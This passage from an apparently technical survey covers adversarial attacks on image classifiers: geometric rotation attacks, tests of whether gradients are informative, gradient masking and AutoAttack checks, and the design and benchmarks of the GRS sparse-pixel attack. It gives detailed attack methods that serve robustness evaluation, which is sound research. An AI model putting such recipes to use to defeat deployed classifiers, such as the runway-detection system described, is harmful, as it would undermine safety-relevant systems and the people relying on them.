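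GeoRobust's guarantee requires only a limit on how fast the margin changes, whereas the usual guarantee for gradient steps requires a limit on how fast the *slope* changes. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear interpolation keeps the rate of change bounded, but its slopes jump at whole-pixel shifts, as in the three-pixel example, so the guarantee for gradient steps doesn't apply. However, the number of iterations GeoRobust needs to guarantee a result within ε of the worst case grows like (1/ε)ⁿ for n parameters, so halving ε takes up to 8 times as many iterations with three parameters and up to 32 times as many with five.

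On an ImageNet model, random sampling and a fine grid search both reduced accuracy to 58% when the attack could only rotate the image. When it could vary four parameters (the angle, two shifts and the scale), accuracy fell to 49% with random sampling and 46% with the grid. GeoRobust's figures, which rest on an estimate of the lowest margin, were within two percentage points of the grid's throughout.

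*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) extended the comparison to an aircraft landing system. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. The attack rolls the image by up to 30° and succeeds if the computed position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres. On 100 images, APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, did no better than random search, and it did worse when the attacks could also change the contrast. GeoRobust was the strongest attack at every limit on the roll angle.

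With rolls of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the gap to local peaks, but the set-up also puts gradients at a disadvantage. If the network misses the runway, the error is set to 5,000 metres, a jump that the gradient doesn't reflect. APGD also had to use a differentiable substitute for the usual solver. The substitute's typical errors were similar to the usual solver's, but some were very large.

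### Rotating by search, changing pixels by gradient

Engstrom and colleagues tested one hybrid, in which grid search or random sampling chooses the rotation and translation, and PGD changes the pixel values within a small limit.

The combined attack lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each part caused alone, which suggests that the spatial and pixel changes exploit largely separate weaknesses. Grid search still reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model trained against pixel attacks to 6.0%, which also supports this.

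The grid version searches for the transformation that works best together with PGD, which takes a lot of compute if PGD has to run at every grid point. Even ten steps per point would take 775 × 30 = 23,250 units. Choosing the transformation first and then running PGD once would take about 805 units, but it could miss a rotation that does damage only when combined with PGD's pixel changes.

The order of the rotation and the pixel changes also matters. Hsiung and colleagues used gradients to compute both in an attack on an ImageNet model trained against pixel attacks. Rotating first fooled the model on 60.6% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 52.5% for changing the pixels first. Pixel changes computed after the rotation fit the image the model receives, whereas rotating afterwards moves and blurs the changes already made.

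## How do researchers test whether a gradient is informative?

A gradient is informative only if it predicts, better than chance, which allowed changes bring the attack closer to success. Researchers test separately whether the software computes the gradient correctly, whether the gradient predicts the effect of the moves the attack can make, and whether using it makes the attack stronger. The results can differ. For example, the chain rule gives exact gradients for rotations, yet following them finds few adversarial examples, and in some cases a wrong gradient is more useful than a correct one.

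### Is the computed gradient correct?

The usual check compares a computed slope with a finite difference, the kind of estimate that zeroth-order attacks use, here with one query a small distance h to either side of the variable's current value:

(ℓ(x + h) − ℓ(x − h)) / 2h

The finite-difference estimate should be close to the slope from the backward pass. Checking every variable of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, so testers can instead check a few variables, or one random direction that changes all of them at once.

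If h is too large, the slope changes over the step, and the two numbers differ even though the code is right. If h is too small, rounding errors dominate. With 32-bit numbers and a loss of about 2, rounding can shift the estimated slope by about 0.1 when h is 0.000001, but only by about 0.0001 when h is 0.001. If the model makes random choices, the two runs have to use the same ones, or the difference will mostly be noise.

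A gradient can pass a finite-difference check and still be useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters its level, so the correct gradient and the finite difference are both zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around such defences by running the model normally in the forward pass but treating the rounding step in the backward pass as if it left its input unchanged. This approximate gradient would fail a finite-difference check, but it usually points in a direction that helps the attack.

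Rounding inside the computer can have the same effect as rounding in the model. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum weighted by the wrong classes' probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's probability rounds to exactly zero if its score is more than about 104 below the highest. If this happens to every wrong class, the gradient is zero. The loss rounds to zero as well, so a finite difference also gives a slope of zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a CIFAR-10 model on which almost every slope vanished this way. APGD on the cross-entropy left 79.7% of images correctly classified, compared with 81.3% without an attack.

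Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD much stronger. Croce and Hein also introduced a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. With this loss and five restarts, APGD left 44.5% of images correctly classified.

Gradients can also become uninformative by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marked ballots that, after ordinary training, often assigned all the probability to one class, which made their gradients zero. Croce and Hein's loss needs at least three classes and these classifiers had only two, but a modified version of the loss solved the problem.

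Some gradients are inexact because computing them fully takes too much memory. Purification defences clean an image in many random steps before classifying it, and evaluators have often approximated the gradient through those steps. Du and Hill (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all. Their attacks found weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed. An exact gradient matters less when the attack checks each change. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) attacks language models using a predicted gradient, which takes less computation than the backward pass it replaces, but still uses the true loss to choose which change to keep.

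### Does the gradient predict the moves?

One measure of a gradient's direction is its cosine similarity with a reference direction. For two vectors a and b it is

cos = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The reference can be the true gradient, if the tester wants to judge an estimate, or the best possible change, if it is known. A low cosine can be far better than chance. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so an estimate made with 50 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, which has a cosine of 0.13, is several times above the chance level. But a perfect cosine with the true gradient shows only that the estimate is accurate, and an accurate estimate won't predict the attack's moves if the true gradient doesn't.

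*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares PGD with the best possible attack on small linear networks, for which that attack can be calculated. The cosine between PGD's changes and the best ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random changes. In a linear network the slope of each class score is the same everywhere, so this was about the easiest possible test of a gradient.

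For larger moves, a tester can use the gradient to predict the change in loss or margin for a sample of candidates, then run the model on each and compare the predicted change with the actual one. This takes one query per candidate. In this constructed example, an attacker has five candidate moves, and "gain" means the fall in the margin.

| Move | Predicted gain | True gain | Predicted rank | True rank |
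|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 |

The predictions are between 2 and 50 times too large. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and true gains follow a straight line. The average gains are 0.6 and 0.06. We multiply each move's two deviations from these averages and add the products:

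0.025 + 0.016 + 0.009 − 0.028 − 0.028 = −0.006

The squared deviations add up to 2.5 for the predictions and 0.025 for the true gains. The correlation is therefore −0.006 / √(2.5 × 0.025) = −0.024, or practically zero.

Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a move's two ranks and n is the number of moves, it equals

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

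An attacker who tests the moves in their predicted order finds the best one on the second try, so the gradient is useful here despite the Pearson correlation of zero. An attacker who relied on the predicted sizes would take move E without checking and gain a fifth of what was available. (Five moves are too few for a real test, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 4%, reach 0.9 by luck.)

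Neither correlation measures whether the moves help. If every true gain in the table were 0.05 lower, both correlations would be the same, but four of the five moves would make the attack worse. Sign agreement, the share of moves for which the predicted and true changes have the same sign, would reflect this by dropping from five out of five to one out of five. However, the chance level for sign agreement is rarely 50%. If 95% of moves are harmful, a rule that labels every move harmful is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the helpful ones.

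Spearman correlation can also be high when the gradient is useless to an attack. Suppose a gradient ranks 1,000 candidates correctly, except that it puts the ten worst at the top. The correlation is still 0.94, but an attack that tries the top ten first wastes ten queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a milder version of this problem on some ImageNet models, where adding the highest-ranked pixels made the attack slightly worse on average.

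The acceptance rate measures more directly whether a gradient helps an attack. From the same starting state, the tester draws some proposals with the gradient's help and others at random, and counts how many of each improve the true loss. If 6% of the guided proposals and 2% of the random ones improve it, the ratio is 3. At that ratio, both methods use the same compute per accepted move if every guided proposal takes three forward-pass units and every random one takes one. However, the gradient doesn't change until the attack accepts a move, so code that reuses it needs only about 19 units per accepted move, compared with 50 for random proposals. The ratio counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, so recording the average gain is also useful.

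When there are few possible changes, a tester can try them all. There are 8,192 ways to set one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to one of the eight extreme colours, so trying them all is feasible. With two pixels, there are about 33.5 million. For rotations, the closest substitute is to try a fine grid of angles.

### Why the place of the test matters

Testing the gradient at the unchanged image is convenient because every attack can start there. But an attack mostly evaluates the model at altered images, where the gradient may be more or less reliable than it is at the original.

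The gradient can become less reliable during a search because the search has already used up the moves that the gradient predicted well. The easiest images also drop out as the attack breaks them, so a test after 1,000 steps covers only the harder ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore measures acceptance during the search. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the acceptance advantage of guided proposals fell from 3–11 times at step 100 to 2–5 times at step 1,000. Testing the same images at both points would show how much of such a fall comes from the change in images.

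A gradient can also become steadier as an attack proceeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on two models for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One model was trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other against changes of up to 0.2. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the 0.1 model and 0.20 for the 0.2 model, but the 0.2 model's average rose later in the run. Testing only at the start would have made that model's gradients look more erratic than they were for much of the attack.

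The cosine between successive gradients is also a poor indicator of robustness. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the two models had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, even though their cosines differed greatly. Durgule also argues that average loss curves don't show differences in robustness, since the two models had similar curves but robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves come from attacks limited to 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks limited to 0.2. At 0.1, the models were about equally robust, so we would expect similar curves.

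### Does the gradient make the attack stronger?

The most direct test is to replace the gradient with random numbers and keep the rest of the attack the same. The random numbers should have the same spread of values as the real gradient, because an attack that favours large values behaves differently if a few of them dominate. Shuffling the real gradient's values among the variables preserves this spread.

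Researchers can compare gradient-guided and random versions of an attack at equal steps or at equal compute. Comparing them at equal steps shows whether the gradient carries useful information, but it favors the gradient-guided version because the random one needs no backward pass. At equal compute, the random version could take up to three times as many steps, and only that comparison shows whether the gradient is worth computing. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that a gradient-guided attack on language models did not significantly outperform unguided greedy search even with equal steps, candidates and starting points.

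Small differences in robust accuracy need a statistical test. Both attacks run on the same images, so the test uses only the images that exactly one attack breaks. In one comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, GRS alone broke 15 images and Sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 6, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that GRS is better.

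A gradient that scores well on single moves may still produce a weaker attack. It may keep proposing the same few changes, or lead quickly to a poor local optimum that a less precise search would have avoided. In single-step predictions, GRS's proposals were more likely to succeed on most models when it followed the gradient's ranking of new pixels more closely. But over full runs on the two models used for tuning, this setting produced the weakest attack of those tested. Conversely, on a model trained against sparse attacks, no measure of single moves favoured the gradient, yet accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower under GRS than under Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists this result as unexplained.

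### How researchers learned to look for gradient masking

Masking became a central concern in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of those seven defences completely and one partially.

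They found three causes and used a different remedy for each. Some defences contained steps with no usable slope, such as rounding, so the attack used the approximate backward pass. Others made random choices that made the gradient from a single run unreliable, so the attack averaged over many runs. The rest passed the input through so many repeated computations that the slopes shrank to nothing or exploded. For these, the attack searched over a different set of variables that let it skip the repeated computations.

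Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs, while noting that they may not cover every case:

- One gradient step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

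Researchers still overlook these signs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a published defence. Sabre's original evaluation showed higher accuracy after 100 PGD steps than after a single gradient step, and it included no gradient-free attack. Fixing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

### Using a gradient-free attack as a check

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, turns one of the warning signs into a rule that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, both on average and on individual inputs. An attacker with the model's gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so if the gradient-free attack does better, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

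This check is only as reliable as the gradient-free attack it uses. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They instead limited the total length of the change to 2.5, a setting in which the model was known to have masked gradients. They allowed each black-box attack 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Method | Robust accuracy (%) |
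|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | gradients | 69.2 |
| PGD, 100 starts | gradients | 36.0 |
| Bandits | estimated gradients | 32.4 |
| SimBA | search, one direction at a time | 75.8 |
| SignHunter | search over signs | 94.9 |
| Square Attack | random search | 2.4 |

Comparing PGD with SimBA or SignHunter would have shown no sign of gradient masking. SignHunter did badly because it only tried changing every pixel by the same amount, which uses this kind of limit poorly. Comparing PGD with Bandits would have raised suspicion, but only Square Attack showed that the model had almost no robustness.

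*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the rule. It concludes that all but one of the models were free of masking because SPSA, which estimates a gradient from random changes, was weaker than PGD. The conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. SPSA used 16 random samples for most models, and the images have 784 pixels, so by the q/d formula the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.14. SPSA was therefore likely to be weaker than PGD with or without masking. It also estimated the slope from changes of at most 0.001, so both attacks would fail if the loss were flat around the input.

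Randomness in a model can also weaken a gradient-free attack, because a change to the image may appear to help only by chance. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds randomness to its predictions. APGD, which averaged 20 gradients per step, left 48.8% of images correctly classified. Square Attack, which averaged 20 runs per candidate but was limited to 1,000 steps, left 78.6%.

The rule assumes that gradient attacks are normally strong in the search space being tested. Engstrom and colleagues found that random draws beat gradient steps on rotations. This shows only that the gradient is of little use for finding adversarial rotations, and doesn't establish that the model masks its gradients for pixel changes.

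Croce and Hein built the check into AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. It runs APGD twice, once on the cross-entropy and once on a version of their new loss. It also runs FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Square Attack accounts for a large part of the computation, since the two APGD attacks together take at most 1,000 gradient steps, or 3,000 units.

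AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Square Attack was usually weaker than the best gradient attack on CIFAR-10, as the rule predicts, but it was the strongest or joint strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST models. It was also clearly the strongest against a CIFAR-10 defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the loss jump erratically. Square Attack left 20.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 32.3% for the better APGD attack, and FAB caused no additional misclassifications.

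### Finding the fault inside the attack

When Square Attack beats a gradient attack, the result shows that the gradient attack failed, but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) proposed six automatic tests of the gradient attack itself, none of which needs a gradient-free attack.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Approximate the faulty step in the backward pass |
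| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input differs from the loss at the input by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless final point | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
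| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Silent success was common because the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point instead of the best one. Other failures were easy to fix. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 reduced the robust accuracy of one defence, a set of deliberately diverse models, from 48% to 0%.

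To repair the gradient on k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points at every step. With more steps and corrected code, they reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. That suggests the smoothed gradient was a better guide than random search, although they tested only 100 images, so their figure isn't directly comparable with AutoAttack's. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, at about 6,000 units per step, which is more than Square Attack's entire budget in AutoAttack.

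RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags an evaluation when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beats the gradient attacks. This check can disagree with the unconstrained-attack test. Pintor and colleagues tested six published robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. Croce and Hein had found nothing unusual on one of the six, a CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled images. On that model, the best gradient attack beat Square Attack, leaving 59.5% of images correctly classified compared with 66.6%.

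Pintor and colleagues did not go on to find a stronger attack on any of the six models. An unconstrained attack can get stuck far from the original image, where an attack limited to changes of 8/255 never reaches. The unconstrained attack's failure is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the gradient is uninformative within the limit.

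## What happens when the gradient proposes pixel changes and the loss decides?

An attack that changes only a few pixels has to choose the pixels and their new colours. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well gradients predict the effect of both choices. The results influenced the design of GRS, the paper's hybrid attack.

The attacker may change at most k pixels, and each changed pixel may take any colour. In most of the experiments, k is 20 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and 50 for an ImageNet image, which has 50,176. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, so no search can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

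A limit on the number of changed pixels is awkward for gradient steps because an attack can't move gradually from one choice of pixels to another. If two images each have 20 changed pixels, with none in common, the image halfway between them has 40. PGD₀, an older attack, takes an ordinary gradient step on the whole image and then undoes all but k of the pixel changes, where k is the limit. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a random search that easily beat PGD₀. On one ImageNet network with 50 changed pixels, PGD₀ left 18.8% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 4.2%.

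### The attacks that GRS builds on

sPGD gives every pixel a colour and a score, and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. Each iteration moves the colours by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign and adjusts the scores by gradient ascent. The cut-off at the top k has no usable slope, so sPGD leaves it out of the backward pass. Small adjustments to the scores usually leave the top k unchanged, which is why the attack needs to redraw its mask at random when it gets stuck.

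The projected variant of sPGD updates the colours of only the pixels that are currently changed. The unprojected variant updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when it enters the mask. *Sparse-PGD* describes the projected variant as better at refining a choice of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring new choices.

Sparse-RS swaps several pixels per step early in the run and fewer later on. It proposes blindly but still makes steady progress, because it keeps only improvements. Suppose that γ of an image's N pixels are helpful, and that the attack succeeds once r of its k changed pixels are helpful ones. If it already has j helpful pixels, a single swap improves the loss only if it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability is

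(k − j)/k · (γ − j)/(N − k)

The expected number of steps is the sum of the inverses of these probabilities, from j = 0 to r − 1. Croce and colleagues proved a formula of this kind for linear models. With N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10, finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps, the tenth takes about 45, and all ten take about 300. An attack that accepts every step, such as sPGD, does much worse if its gradient is uninformative, because each image it tries has at most a 1 in 70 million chance of containing ten helpful pixels.

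Sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of both sPGD variants and Sparse-RS, uses up to 70,000 forward-pass units per image. Only images that survive the first two attacks come close to that maximum.

### How well did the gradient predict pixel changes?

Recolouring one pixel can change the image by a squared distance of 3. If λ is the most that the pixel's slopes can change per unit of distance, the gradient guarantees that a change that large will be an improvement only if it predicts a gain of more than 1.5λ. This condition is hard to meet on a rugged loss surface. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that the surface is more rugged for attacks on a few pixels than for attacks that limit the size of the change.

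To measure the errors directly, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran an early form of the attack on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models and stopped it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each stop, it took 64 images that the attack had not yet broken and tested every pixel the attack could add, in the colour the gradient indicated, and every pixel the attack could drop.

The table gives the results before step 1,000. The nine robust CIFAR-10 models come from RobustBench. sAT and sTRADES are CIFAR-10 models trained against sPGD.

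| Measure | Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | sAT and sTRADES | Four robust ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain from adding a pixel (Pearson) | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Ranking of pixels to add (Spearman) | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.24 and −0.17 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Ranking of pixels to drop (Spearman) | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Recommended colour is the best of the eight extremes (chance: 12.5%) | 26% to 36% | 13% and 11% | 15% to 23% |

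The gradient predicted the size of the gains poorly everywhere. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, it predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% of its ranking would lower the margin by 0.46 on average, but the actual fall was 0.07. On a robust ImageNet model, it predicted a fall of 0.07, but the margin rose by 0.02. The pixels with the steepest slopes also tended to have the fastest-changing slopes.

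The recommended colours were more reliable than the pixel rankings, though still far from perfect. Choosing a colour requires only the signs of three slopes at one pixel, while choosing a pixel requires comparing predictions for thousands of pixels, each with its own error. On sAT and sTRADES, the colours were no better than chance and the rankings were worse than chance.

On ImageNet, the gradient was much better at ranking pixels to drop than pixels to add. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that every pixel the attack has already changed passed a test on the true loss, so these pixels really differ in how much they contribute. Most of the 50,000 unchanged pixels would have almost no effect, so their ranking mostly reflects errors in the gradient's estimates.

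On CIFAR-10, which older attack won was also related to how reliable the drop ranking was. sPGD beat Sparse-RS on the five models where the correlation was at least 0.36 and lost on the seven where it was at most 0.25. This pattern did not hold on ImageNet, where Sparse-RS beat sPGD on two models with correlations of about 0.65.

### One step of GRS

GRS starts by changing k random pixels to random colours. It then computes the gradient of the margin, or of the cross-entropy while the margin is still large. Each unchanged pixel gets an add score, which is the largest decrease in the margin that the gradient predicts for any colour.

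For example, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the margin's slopes for its three channels are (−0.3, +0.1, −0.2). Raising the first channel to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Lowering the second to 0 should lower it by 0.09, and raising the third to 1 should lower it by 0.10. The add score is the sum of these, 0.43. If GRS picks this pixel, it will set the colour to (1, 0, 1).

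Each changed pixel gets a drop score, a gradient-based estimate of how much the margin would rise if the pixel went back to its original colour. Pixels with low scores are the best ones to restore.

GRS then draws the pixels to swap at random, with odds that depend on the scores. It rescales each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives a pixel with rescaled score z a weight of

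exp(z / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the draw almost uniform, and a low one makes it follow the ranking closely. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For drops, it reverses the sign of the scores and uses T = 1, so a pixel whose contribution is two standard deviations below average is about 7.4 times as likely to be dropped as an average one.

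The number of pixels swapped starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points in the run. GRS gives the new pixels their recommended colours and evaluates the model on the result. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the new image and its gradient. Otherwise it returns to the previous image and bars every pixel it has just tried to add or drop. Those pixels stay barred until GRS accepts a swap or has too few pixels left to choose from. With k = 20 and one pixel swapped at a time, GRS therefore tries dropping each of the 20 pixels once before it repeats any.

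The bars matter most on ImageNet, where a few pixels have extreme scores. A pixel 20 standard deviations above average is about 150 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at temperature T = 4, and almost 500 million times as likely at T = 1. Without the bars, an attack could propose the same useless pixel over and over. Even with them, T = 1 worked less well than T = 4 for additions, leaving 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified on the two ImageNet models used for tuning, compared with 7.4% and 7.8%.

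### What can a misleading gradient cost?

With greedy acceptance, a misleading gradient can only waste steps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also proves a limit on the waste. Let μ be the average rescaled score of the moves that would really help. If μ is positive, the gradient tends to favour helpful moves, and if it is negative, the gradient tends to favour the others. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the acceptance rate, as a multiple of the rate for blind proposals, is at least

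exp( μ/T − 1/(2T²) )

Proposing moves with the gradient instead of drawing them blindly multiplies the probability of a move with score z by exp(z/T)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(z/T) over all moves. The acceptance rate is therefore multiplied by the average of this factor over the helpful moves. That average is at least exp(μ/T)/Z, where μ is the mean score of the helpful moves, because an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, Z is exp(1/(2T²)).

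| Temperature | Helpful gradient (μ = 1) | Uninformative (μ = 0) | Misleading (μ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

At a temperature of 4, the attack risks losing a quarter of its accepted moves for a guaranteed increase of a quarter. At 1, the possible gain and loss are both larger. A swap combines an addition and a drop, and their factors multiply. If both of GRS's rankings were this misleading, the guarantee would fall to 0.75 × 0.22, or about 17% of the blind rate.

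This happened on sTRADES. With blind additions, the estimated acceptance rate of a single swap was 2.6% when the drops were also blind and 1.3% when they were drawn at T = 1. The barred list makes up for this by forcing the attack to try other pixels. GRS left 58.0% of that model's images correctly classified with the list and 62.0% without it.

The guarantee is also weaker when the scores have extreme outliers. Suppose one pixel out of 50,000 scores 50 standard deviations above the mean. At T = 4, it alone adds about 5.4 to Z, which would otherwise be close to 1, so every other pixel becomes about six times less likely to be drawn. The measured drop in success rate on three robust ImageNet models was smaller than sixfold. Proposals that used T = 4 for both additions and drops, without a barred list, succeeded 20% to 55% less often than proposals that chose pixels blindly and used the same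 colouring rule.

### How GRS compares with the ensemble

The main comparison covers 18 settings. Thirteen are on CIFAR-10, with 5 or 10 changed pixels for the standard model and 20 for the others. The other five are on ImageNet, with 50 changed pixels. Each attack had up to 10,000 steps on 1,000 or 2,000 images not used for tuning. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for eight of the settings.

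| Model | Better sPGD variant | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag (ℓ₂) | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
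| ImageNet, XCiT | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Maximum units per image | 30,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it on 17 of the 18 settings. Its advantage was statistically significant on seven CIFAR-10 settings and one ImageNet setting, which used XCiT, a transformer. On nine others, the difference was not significant. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed.

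On the CIFAR-10 models that were timed, GRS also ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than the ensemble's three attacks run in full, partly because the published Sparse-RS code is slow.

An early version of GRS was also tested with almost as much compute as the ensemble. This version dropped pixels at a temperature of 4, had no barred list and spent a quarter of its steps on colours, but on CIFAR-10 it was as strong overall as the final version. With 23,000 steps, or 69,000 units, it was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and significantly weaker on one. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps used less compute than the single long run but did better on nine settings, so starting again from different pixels was usually more useful than continuing the same search.

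GRS lost most clearly on the Sehwag model, which had been trained to resist changes of limited total length. The ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. Each sPGD variant also beat GRS on its own, one of them by only 0.1 points. The gradient was unusually informative on this model. Before step 100, proposals based on it succeeded about 11 times as often as those of Sparse-RS. This may favour sPGD, which can adjust every colour at once. But the gradient was almost as informative on a similar model where GRS beat both variants, so this can't be the whole explanation.

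GRS also did worse than the ensemble on the standard ImageNet model when it could change 100 pixels. It left 0.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.3% for the ensemble, a difference of six images. With 50 pixels, the ensemble was significantly stronger in one of three repeated runs.

### Which parts of the attack matter?

Greedy acceptance had by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every candidate, classification accuracy under attack was 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points higher on five CIFAR-10 settings and 9.1 to 24.0 points higher on ImageNet.

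The GRS experiment shows that a search with random proposals needs to test them on the true loss, but not that sPGD would improve by the same amount if it rejected bad steps. On the Gowal model, the version of GRS that accepted every proposal left 26.1% of images correctly classified, while sPGD, which also accepts every step, left 9.4%. A random search that accepts every swap keeps undoing its progress, whereas sPGD takes smaller steps and follows the gradient more closely.

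The gradient contributed less. The following changes to the early version of GRS show how many points each use of the gradient contributed on the same five CIFAR-10 settings.

| Change | Increase in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Choose the pixels to add and drop blindly | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Give new pixels random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| Use no gradient at all | 1.3 to 5.9 |

Colours mattered more than positions, as the measurements of single moves would suggest. For ImageNet, the evidence that the gradient helps to choose additions is weak. With the barred list, replacing the gradient's choice of additions with a blind choice made results 1.4 points worse on one tuning model and 0.2 points worse on the other. Each figure comes from 500 images, so the differences are seven images and one image.

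The final settings for ImageNet came from comparing variants on those same 500 images, which could have exaggerated their benefit, but the benefit persisted on new images. The gains over the early version were 3.2 and 1.8 points during tuning, and 2.3 and 2.8 points on new images. On the three ImageNet models not used for tuning, the gains were 0.9 to 1.6 points.

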